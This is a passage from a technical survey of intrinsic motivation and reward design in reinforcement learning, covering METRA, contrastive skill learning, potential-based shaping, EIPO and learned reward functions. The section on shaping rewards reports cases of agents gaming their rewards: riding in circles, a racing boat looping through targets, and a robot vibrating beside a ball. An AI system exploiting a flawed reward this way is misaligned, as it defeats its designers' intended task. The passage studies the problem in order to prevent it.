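Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance between the first and last states in the direction of z. Rocking back and forth therefore earns a METRA agent nothing, whereas a DIAYN agent receives its full reward for every step it spends in a recognisable pose. METRA's total reward in an episode is limited only by the distance the agent can cover before the episode ends.

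The learned space needs a limit, since otherwise the network could increase the reward just by stretching distances. Park and colleagues require that

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states that are one step apart. Two states that are k steps apart can then be at most k units apart in the learned space. Bending a leg might take five steps, so it can add at most five units, while crossing a large room might take 200 steps and add up to 200. The network earns more by using its few dimensions for the robot's position than for its poses. Measuring distance in steps also works for camera images, where two pictures may differ greatly in their pixels although the robot has barely moved.

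Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods in five environments, with eight runs for most comparisons. Agents received direct sensor readings in the ant and half-cheetah environments, and 64-by-64 images in the four-legged robot, humanoid and kitchen environments. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around for the image-based four-legged robot and humanoid. DIAYN and the other skill methods explored little of those two environments. ICM, RND and APT, which reward exploration without learning separate skills, did not fully cover the ant's environment even with direct sensor readings. The ant has 29 observed features and so many possible combinations of joint angles that an agent can keep finding new ones without going anywhere.

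The main measure of coverage for the moving robots was where they went on the floor, and only the kitchen used a list of tasks. This suits METRA, and a method that taught a robot many useful movements on the spot would score poorly. The later tasks are better evidence that the skills were useful. A higher-level policy that chose among METRA's fixed skills had the best or nearly the best results on five tasks, with four runs each. METRA also did best on five goal-reaching tasks without any further training. The program simply pointed z from the current state towards the goal in the learned space:

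z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

METRA undervalues journeys that take much longer than the return trip. If dropping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 50, the learned distance can be no more than one in either direction. The reward also favours movement in a straight line through the learned space, which may exclude some useful behaviour. Park and colleagues did not test METRA on Atari games or in environments whose rules change, and they gave the robots coloured floors so that the images would show each robot's position.

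### A mutual-information explanation of METRA

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that skill learning does not have to abandon mutual information, as METRA's success had seemed to show. METRA's limit on distance is supposed to hold for every pair of neighbouring states, but training enforces it only on average. They prove that, at the best solution, the average squared distance between neighbouring states equals 1, so some steps can be longer if others are shorter.

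They then show that METRA's training of φ closely approximates a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and the agent's transitions:

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ average of [(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − average of [log average of e^((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

The first part is large when the agent's movement matches its skill. The second part subtracts more when the movement would also match many randomly chosen skills z′. On this account, φ learns much the same thing in METRA as in a method explicitly based on mutual information.

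The difference is in the policy's reward, which in METRA contains only the first part. Suppose the learned space has two dimensions and the agent moves exactly in the direction of z. For movements of length 1, 5 and 10, the full expression gives rewards of 0.76, 1.70 and 2.06, while METRA's reward equals the length. With both parts, each extra unit of distance adds less reward than the one before, much as in DIAYN, whereas with the first part alone every unit adds the same amount. Zheng and colleagues call the second part an anti-exploration term and report that agents cover more of the state space without it.

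Their method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ directly on the contrastive bound, so it doesn't need METRA's separate mechanism for limiting distances. It keeps METRA's reward for the policy but changes how the agent estimates future reward. Because the reward is a product of z and the change in φ, the agent can learn the discounted sum of future changes in φ and multiply it by z.

On six simulated control tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA in both exploration and later tasks. This weakens the claim that the Wasserstein measure is what makes skills travel far, since CSF doesn't use it. Zheng and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time and found that good performance depended on leaving out the anti-exploration term and on scoring a skill by the product of z and the change in φ.

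### Choosing a kind of diversity

DIAYN, METRA and CSF each build in one idea of what makes two skills different. Lintunen instead lets the user supply a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical skills and less for skills that differ. His method, VendiRL, compares every pair of the n skills, puts the results in an n-by-n table K, and calculates the Vendi Score:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

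Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1. The score can be read as the effective number of different skills. Eight identical skills score 1 and eight completely dissimilar ones score 8. Two skills with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score about 1.75.

Lintunen first used the score as a measurement. With a similarity function based on how much the paths of two skills overlap, eight random skills in a two-dimensional space scored 2.646, while eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.617. The score agrees with the plotted paths, at least in this case, where the difference is easy to see.

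VendiRL also uses the score as a reward. The program stores a recent path for each skill, and after every step it updates the path of the skill in use and recalculates the score. Lintunen trained eight skills in a small square with each of three similarity functions:

- **Angle between average positions.** The skills spread out in different directions around the origin.
- **Distance between average positions.** The skills pushed away from one another.
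- **Difference in spread.** Some skills stayed in a small area and others ranged widely.

A combination of the first and third functions produced 16 skills that differed in both direction and spread.

The choice of function can bring back the problem of small movements. Two skills 1 cm from the origin in opposite directions have the same angle between them as two skills a metre away in opposite directions, so the first function gives no extra reward for distance. The second does, but the user has to know that position matters. VendiRL requires the user to make this choice explicitly.

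These were proof-of-concept tests in two dimensions. Lintunen did not test whether the skills help with later tasks, and he expects difficulties with larger numbers of skills. The time to calculate the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of skills, so each calculation would take roughly 1,000 times as long with 80 skills as with eight.

### What mutual-information skills can cover

Ideally, an agent that learns skills before it knows its task would have a suitable skill for any task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that maximising mutual information does not achieve this, however many skills the agent learns. They also prove that the learned skills are the best starting point in a more limited sense.

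Their argument represents each policy by ρ(s), the discounted share of time it spends in each state. With three states, each policy is a point in a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, because an agent can mix any two policies to get any point on the line between them. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum of ρ(s) × r(s) over all states, which always has a maximum at a corner. Every corner is also the best point for some reward, so a complete set of skills would need one for each corner.

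The mutual information between skills and states equals the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution, ρ(s), and the average distribution across skills. Maximising it gives probability only to the policies whose distributions are furthest from that average. These lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so every skill is the best policy for some task. But corners closer to the average get no probability, and adding more skill codes only duplicates existing skills. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the agent learns only two distinct skills.

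A small example shows what an agent can miss. Suppose it chooses one of three doors and then stays in the room it reaches:

| Door | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses doors 1 and 2 half the time each and never uses door 3. Averaged over these two skills, the agent reaches room A 47.5% of the time, room B 47.5% and room C 5%. Each skill's distribution over rooms diverges from this average by 0.46 nats, while door 3's diverges by only 0.02. If a later task rewards reaching room C, an agent that uses door 3 succeeds 10% of the time, but one limited to the learned skills succeeds only 5%.

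The positive result concerns an agent that can adapt after it learns the task. Eysenbach and colleagues give such an agent a starting distribution ρ(s) and let it move to a new distribution ρ*(s) at a cost:

cost = (best possible average reward − average reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The part in brackets is regret, the reward the agent still misses after adapting. The second part is the price of changing its behaviour. The theorem considers the worst task for each starting point:

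min over ρ of [max over r of (lowest cost)] = max over p(z) of I(S; Z)

The best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and the worst-case cost equals that mutual information. In the door example, no other starting point can guarantee a cost below 0.46. An agent that starts from the best point can also learn to use door 3, which is much closer to that point than either door it practised.

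The theorem is a reason to keep training skills on a new task, as in DIAYN's first test, instead of only choosing among fixed ones. DIAYN's and METRA's results show that a higher-level policy can still do well by switching between fixed skills, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best behaviour.

The theorem requires discrete states and an agent that can adapt its state distribution exactly, without collecting data or incurring neural network errors. It also assumes that the algorithm can choose how often to use each skill, whereas DIAYN samples all skills with equal probability. A designer also may not want protection against the worst task. If most later tasks involve walking across a room, skills that cover walking well may be more useful than skills that prepare the agent equally for every possible reward.

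## How intrinsic and task rewards combine

An intrinsic reward can help an agent find the best policy for its task, or it can make a different policy earn the most total reward. In the corridor with the screen, walking to the goal earned the most total reward when the bonus coefficient β was 0.05, but not when it was 0.1. Researchers first studied this distinction with shaping rewards, which a designer adds by hand to reward progress on a task.

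### Shaping rewards that went wrong

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

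In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, the aim is to finish the race quickly, but hitting targets along the course also earns points. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In each case, the agent could return to where it had started and keep the reward it had collected on the way.

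### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping reward avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the task reward does not change which policies are best, whatever Φ is, even if it is a poor guide to the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the agent for the current level of Φ rather than for increasing it.

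Suppose an agent walks around three squares, A, B and C, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 1, the steps from A to B and from B to C each earn 1, and the step from C back to A earns −2, so the loop earns nothing. If the designer rewarded only the increases, as with the bicycle, every lap would earn 2. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the intuition for the theorem is that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop should add up to zero. A more general version of this condition is necessary and sufficient for policy invariance.

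With γ = 0.9, the three steps earn 0.8, 0.7 and −2.1. After discounting, one lap is worth 0.8 + 0.63 − 1.701 = −0.271, and walking around the loop forever is worth −1. Standing still on A costs 0.1 per step, which also adds up to −1. The totals match because the potentials cancel in pairs:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that by choosing a different action. If Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in that state loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

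Episodes that end need one more condition, because the sum after N steps also contains γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the final state, and the agent can influence where it finishes. Suppose γ = 1 and the starting potential is 0. An exit with a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0 would earn the agent 1 in total, while an exit with no task reward and a potential of 5 would earn it 5. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential of all terminal states to zero, which reduces the total at the second exit to 0.

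A good potential makes learning easier by giving immediate feedback. In the corridor, the best returns available four and three steps from the goal are 0.729 and 0.81. If the designer uses the best returns as potentials, an agent four steps from the goal earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 for a step towards it and −0.139 for a step away, so it can tell which way to go before it has reached the goal. Ng and colleagues suggested this potential and found that it sped up learning in a grid world, although a designer rarely knows the best returns in advance. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the agent with better value estimates. The potential can also change during training without breaking the guarantee, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps improving its potential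 as the agent learns.

### Bonuses that depend on history

The original theorem does not cover most intrinsic rewards, because they depend on the agent's past behaviour as well as the current step. For example, a count bonus of 1/√N gives the agent a total of 3 on its first lap around the three squares and 1.5 on its fourth. No fixed potential can produce these rewards, and no later penalty cancels them. NovelD does not penalise decreases in novelty, much as the bicycle reward did not penalise riding away from the goal, but NovelD's first-visit rule prevents the agent from collecting the reward on every lap.

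*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced a way to convert such bonuses, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the program waits until the last step of the episode and then subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated. For an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the reward on the last step is

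F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discount on the later deduction. For example, with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the deduction on the last step is 1.79. The discounted total is 1 + 0.45 − 1.45 = 0.

An agent that fully accounted for the later deduction would ignore the bonus. The method helps because the deduction comes late and the agent takes a long time to learn about it. Until then, the agent follows the bonus to new places, where it may find the task reward. The benefit therefore comes during learning, whereas the guarantee concerns the policy that is best once learning is complete.

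The proof requires that each bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND meet this condition, but most rewards for empowerment do not. Forbes and colleagues also warn that the large final deduction can temporarily teach the agent that everything near the end of an episode is bad. With γ = 0.995, a bonus of 0.02 on the first step of a 640-step episode becomes a deduction of about 0.49 on the last step. Their normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each reward, so the expected deduction is zero.

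Generalized reward matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues developed from PBIM, allows earlier deductions. A program can split a bonus into several deductions as long as they add up to the whole bonus and none comes before the bonus itself. In the version they tested, the program deducts each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ

With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 is followed ten steps later by a deduction of 1.11. If D is zero, the bonus and deduction cancel immediately. If D is at least as long as the episode, the method becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written as a form of GRM.

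### The same best policy, but different learning

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The intrinsic reward was β/n, where n is the number of visits to a position in the current episode, counted separately with and without the key.

This bonus can make waiting worthwhile. For an agent one move from the goal, waiting one step reduces task return by 1 − γ and earns a bonus of β/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits to its square so far. With γ = 0.995 and β = 0.02, waiting reduces task return by 0.005 and earns 0.01 after the first visit and 0.0067 after the second, so the agent does better by waiting. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, waiting reduces task return by 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025. The RND agent that was "dancing with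 skulls" also had a reason to linger after collecting the easy points.

The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where fewer is better. "Failed" means the agent did not learn to reach the goal reliably within 10 million steps.

| Added reward | γ = 0.99, β = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Failed | Failed |
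| Count bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | Failed | Failed |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | Failed | 35.7 |

The plain count bonus made episodes much longer only in the two settings where waiting is worthwhile. GRM with D = 10 kept the benefit of exploring without the delay. By the theorem, every row except the plain count bonus has the same best policies, but some of those agents never learned to reach the goal, so having the same best policies doesn't mean agents will learn equally well in the time available. Each entry also appears to come from a single training run, so small differences between entries mean little.

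A bonus can also slow learning when the task doesn't require one. In a cliff-walking task where the best path takes 13 moves, an agent without a bonus found the best policy after around 500 episodes. An agent with RND needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, while agents with the normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as the one without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues made the test deliberately severe by multiplying the RND reward by 1,000 and slowing its predictor's learning so that the reward would not fade. They expected intrinsic rewards to help in a longer version of the task, but the agent without a bonus was again among the best.

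### Tuning and separating the bonus

Most researchers adjust the bonus's coefficient β rather than convert the bonus. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, show why this is difficult. With a single coefficient for 61 Atari games, RND had an estimated 49% chance of outscoring the same learning algorithm without a bonus. When they tried several coefficients on a smaller set of games, none worked well on every game. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped considerably in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. The difficulty of exploration also poorly predicted the best coefficient, since a large bonus beat a small one in *James Bond*, where exploration is considered easy. Finding a good β can take many training runs, even without searching over whole reward functions, as some programs do.

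Another option is to reduce β during training. If β reaches zero, the agent finishes training on the task reward alone, so the policy that maximises its reward is also the best one for the task. In the corridor, a coefficient that falls steadily from 0.1 to zero drops below the critical value of 0.0729 after 27% of the schedule, and from then on leaving the screen is best. If β falls too early, the agent loses the bonus before it has found the task reward, while a late fall leaves little time to learn the task. Chen and colleagues found that RND with a declining coefficient did better than RND with a fixed one across the Atari games.

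Researchers can also use two separate networks to estimate future task reward and future intrinsic reward. This lets them discount the two rewards differently, or keep counting intrinsic reward past the end of an episode, as Burda and colleagues did. If both estimates use the same discount factor and endpoint, their sum equals a direct estimate of the combined reward, so separating them doesn't change the best policy.

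A shorter horizon for the intrinsic reward doesn't necessarily help either. At the screen with β = 0.1, one more look gives the agent an immediate intrinsic reward of 0.1 and reduces the task return by 0.0729 by delaying it. Even an agent that ignored all later intrinsic rewards would prefer another look, and it would face the same choice on the next step.

### Automatic balancing

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance while the agent learns. Its aim is to maximise the sum of task and intrinsic returns, on the condition that the agent earns as much task return as the best possible policy for the task. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so the program trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy learns from

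(1 + α)r_task + r_int

where α is never negative. At α = 0 the rewards have their original weights, and at α = 4 the task reward counts five times as much. The program updates α with

α ← α − η(J_mixed − J_task)

where J_mixed and J_task are the task returns of the two policies and η is a step size. If the policy with the bonus earns 2 less than the task-only policy and η is 0.1, α rises by 0.2, which favours the task. If it earns more, α falls. The policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collected. This saves data, but it works only if the policies remain similar.

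In a small test, an agent could find a goal at the top of a map or explore a corridor at the bottom where objects changed position every episode. The RND agent was drawn to the corridor and did worse than the agent without a bonus. With EIPO, α fell until the agent began to find the goal, between 500,000 and 1 million frames, and later rose as the agent concentrated on the task.

On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance of outscoring RND with a declining coefficient. Its advantage came mainly from games where a bonus usually hurts. On games where RND already beat the agent without a bonus, EIPO's average normalised score was 436, compared with 427 for RND with rescaled task rewards, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. In *Carnival*, α fell late in training, which shifted the balance away from the task, and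 the score jumped at the same time.

Training two similar policies does not by itself explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested a method that kept a mixed policy close to a task-only policy without comparing the two policies' task returns. This method did no better than RND with rescaled task rewards when measured against the agent without a bonus, and it averaged only 1.54 on the games where RND helps.

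EIPO has no guarantee like the one for potential-based rewards. It compares the agent's policy with another that is still learning, so if neither has found the goal, both earn zero task reward and the condition has no effect. Chen and colleagues also got less consistent gains when they replaced RND with ICM and kept the same settings.

### How much a bonus changes behaviour

Task scores alone do not show whether a bonus changed the final policy, since two agents can earn the same score in different ways. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, therefore compared where agents went as well as what they earned. They used five grid-world maps:

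- **DoorKey-8x8**, the key-and-door task described above
- **Empty-16x16**, an open room with the goal in a corner
- **FourRooms**, with random starting and goal positions
- **RedBlueDoors-8x8**, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one
- **DoorKey-16x16**, a larger version of the first map

The researchers trained agents on each map with no bonus, a count bonus of 1/√N, a bonus for the entropy (randomness) of the policy's actions, and ICM. They also trained agents with a GRM version of each bonus. They did ten runs for each combination of map and method, 350 in total, and chose β by hand for each map and method. The paper gives inconsistent figures for training length, but its settings of 16 environments, 128 frames and 1,000 rounds multiply to about 2 million frames per run.

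The effect of the bonuses on returns depended on the map. On DoorKey-8x8, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task. The count bonus and ICM led to earlier success there, while GRM delayed it. In the empty room, most bonuses helped slightly, but in a few runs the agent later forgot what it had learned. In FourRooms, every bonus except the GRM version of the entropy bonus lowered the average return.

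On RedBlueDoors, the agent without a bonus again failed in two of ten runs. Agents with the plain count bonus or either version of ICM succeeded in all ten, while the plain entropy bonus led to a poor policy. Agents with the GRM version of the count or entropy bonus came close to the best policy in seven runs. On DoorKey-16x16, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four runs without GRM and six with it. With only ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

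To compare behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recorded how often trained agents occupied each square over 5,000 steps, on ten random versions of each map. They defined policy divergence as

D = (1/5000) × Σ|S − S′|

where S and S′ are the numbers of steps that an agent with a bonus and an agent without one spent on a square. The measure runs from 0 for identical visits to 2 for no squares in common. A divergence of 0.40 means that 20% of the agent's time would have to move to other squares to match the comparison. They left out DoorKey-16x16, where most agents had not learned the task.

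| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards alter the final policy "by a fair margin", and their maps of where agents spent time show differences in two environments. In FourRooms, agents with the entropy bonus or ICM spent more time searching within rooms than the agent without a bonus, and were less likely to reach the goal. In RedBlueDoors, the agent with the plain entropy bonus learned to go to the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one.

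However, behaving differently from the agent without a bonus isn't always harmful. In the empty room, the agent without a bonus sometimes took unnecessary turns, while the agent with the entropy bonus followed a nearly perfect path. The measure also ignores the order in which an agent visits squares.

A more serious limitation is that the study never measures divergence between separate runs without a bonus. Two such runs can differ because they started with different random weights or happened to find the goal by different routes. In the empty room, one agent could reach the goal by going along the top and down the right side, while another went down the left side and along the bottom. Their divergence would be close to 2, although neither had a bonus. The figures in the table therefore combine the effect of the bonus with an unknown amount of ordinary variation between runs.

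The largest divergence in the table, 0.99, came from RedBlueDoors, where the entropy bonus had a coefficient of only 0.000001. With six actions, the entropy is at most 1.79, so even receiving the maximum bonus at every step forever would add less than 0.0002 to the discounted return. That could hardly change which policy is best. The bonus may still have affected learning, because some training programs rescale their updates, which magnifies tiny rewards when the agent has found no other reward. Random variation between runs could also explain the result.

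The results for GRM support the same conclusion. Its rewards are policy-invariant, but the average divergence was 0.60 with GRM and 0.59 without it. GRM lowered the divergence in five of twelve comparisons and raised it in seven. The count-bonus comparison is also uneven on two maps, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used a β of 1 without GRM but, with it, 0.05 on FourRooms and 0.1 on RedBlueDoors. They attribute the remaining differences to short training, which may not give agents enough time to reach the best policy.

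Comparing the ten runs without a bonus on each map with one another could provide the missing baseline. If pairs of those runs typically diverged by 0.1, most of the figures in the table would be strong evidence that a bonus changes behaviour, but if they diverged by 0.6, most would be consistent with no effect.

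## Reward functions found by search, learning or a language model

Designers usually choose the formula for an intrinsic reward by hand and adjust its coefficient. A program can instead search over whole reward functions and keep the one whose agents do best at what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formally defined this search in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, basing the definition on evolution. They suggest that animals find play and exploration rewarding because these behaviours helped their ancestors reproduce.

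### The optimal reward problem

The problem has four parts: a learning agent, a set R of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F. The agent learns only from its reward r. At the end of its life, F gives a score to its whole history h. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R of [average of F(h)]

where the average covers environments drawn at random from the range. An outer process chooses the reward and, inside it, the agent learns from that reward. The reward can capture only what the environments have in common, such as the fact that food exists, so each agent still has to learn where its own food is.

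In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

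The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty, although drinking has no fitness value. With this reward, the agent learned to walk back and forth between the water and the food. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be close to 0.04. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

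The penalty helps because it rewards the first half of the trip separately. If the food is five moves from the water and no move fails, the agent reaches it before becoming thirsty again on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of trips. An agent rewarded only for eating must complete such a trip by chance before it has any reason to drink. A positive reward for not being hungry, with zero for everything else, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect it discouraged exploration. The agent's initial value estimates are close to zero, so when it receives a small negative reward for most experiences, actions it hasn't tried look better than those it has.

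The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Two closed boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening a box. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness in the first half. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent 0.04 more reward when a box was half open than when it was not. The agent spent the first half learning to open boxes, and began eating at almost its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based on hunger alone only started learning to open boxes once there was food in them.

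### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

An agent that could always work out the best policy would do best with fitness as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a different reward helps because real agents have limits, and that the best reward depends on which limits they have.

They tested this with an agent that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so it cannot tell which direction to move if the worm is further away than that. The researchers added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Repeating an action it last took there two steps ago earns 0.5, and repeating one from 100 steps ago earns 0.99. They then searched for the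 best weights for this reward and the reward for eating.

The extra reward made no difference to an agent that could not plan at all, because that agent ignored every reward. It also made no difference to an agent that could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach any worm. Between these extremes it helped considerably, and in some cases an agent with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with only the task reward.

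Other experiments gave the agent unlimited planning but incomplete knowledge of its world. In one, the agent could not see the worm until reaching it. In another, it could not distinguish two squares in a dark room, and in a third, its world model did not account for a fan that blew it away from the worm. The last two experiments used a reward for rarely tried actions and another based on recent errors in the agent's world model. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

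| Environment | Random actions | Task reward only | Best reward found | Reference agent without the limit, or avoiding the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

With only the task reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward heavily penalised places where the model made errors, so the agent took the longer route around the room. A curiosity reward would have done the opposite and drawn the agent into the room. The reward weights that worked best in the dark room also gave 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the fan environment, so a reward can suit a type of limitation and not just one map.

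Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a different reward. Their planning experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. They also point out that methods such as reward shaping are mostly meant to reach good final behaviour sooner. In the worm environments, where food keeps moving, the limited agent does best if it never stops exploring.

### Learning the reward by gradient

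Trying every reward function is practical only when there are few candidates. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, represent the reward as a neural network and adjust its parameters by gradient. In the inner loop, an agent starts with a random policy and learns by policy gradient from the network's reward alone. The outer loop updates the network's parameters to increase the task reward that the agent collects over its whole lifetime, which consists of many episodes.

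The outer loop has to work out how a change in the reward would change what the agent learns. In the left-or-right example from the first section, a reward of 1 for going left raised the probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.55. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.60. If only left earns a task reward, the larger intrinsic reward leads to more task reward on the next attempt, so the program increases it. The general update is

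w ← w + α′ · G_life · ∇_θ ln π(a|s) · ∇_w θ

where α′ is a step size, θ are the policy's parameters and G_life is the task return over the rest of the lifetime. The last factor, ∇_w θ, measures how the learned policy depends on the reward. Tracing this dependence through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the program follows only a limited number and uses another network to estimate the task return that comes later.

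The reward network is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It reads the agent's states, actions and task rewards from all its episodes, so it can tell whether the agent has searched a room before even though the policy cannot. In four kinds of grid world, it produced different rewards:

- **A hidden goal.** The goal stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The network rewarded unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going straight back to it. Count bonuses and ICM kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal.
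- **Three objects of unknown value.** Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The network discouraged the agent from touching B, had it try both A and C, and then rewarded the better one.
- **A key and three boxes.** The agent had to pick up a key before it could open a box. The network rewarded this sequence, while agents that learned from the task reward never opened a box.
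- **Values that swap.** A and C exchanged values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to punish the agent's usual choice, which made its policy more random and sped up its adjustment.

The second case shows why the outer loop counts return over the whole lifetime. C is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0, so trying A instead of C lowers the expected return of a single episode. It can still raise the lifetime return, because A is better than C in 37.5% of lifetimes, and an agent that knows both values and always picks the better object averages about 0.40 per episode. When Zheng and colleagues made the outer loop maximise the return of single episodes, results were worse in the three environments with objects. Removing the network's memory of the lifetime made results worse in all four environments.

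The comparison with count bonuses and ICM is uneven, because the reward network had already learned from many lifetimes in the same kind of environment. RL² and MAML are a fairer test, because they also learn across lifetimes, though they store what they learn in a policy. RL² did better than the learned reward, since its agent already knew how to move around, while MAML did worse.

The learned reward had an advantage over the transferred policies when the agent changed. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the effects of the left and right actions and of the up and down actions, both transferred policies did badly. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action it took. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, although it had been trained with policy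 gradient agents. This doesn't contradict Sorg and colleagues, since a reward can help several kinds of agent without being the best one for each. The experiment didn't include a reward trained for Q-learning agents, so it doesn't show how far the transferred reward fell short of one.

### Preferences over game messages

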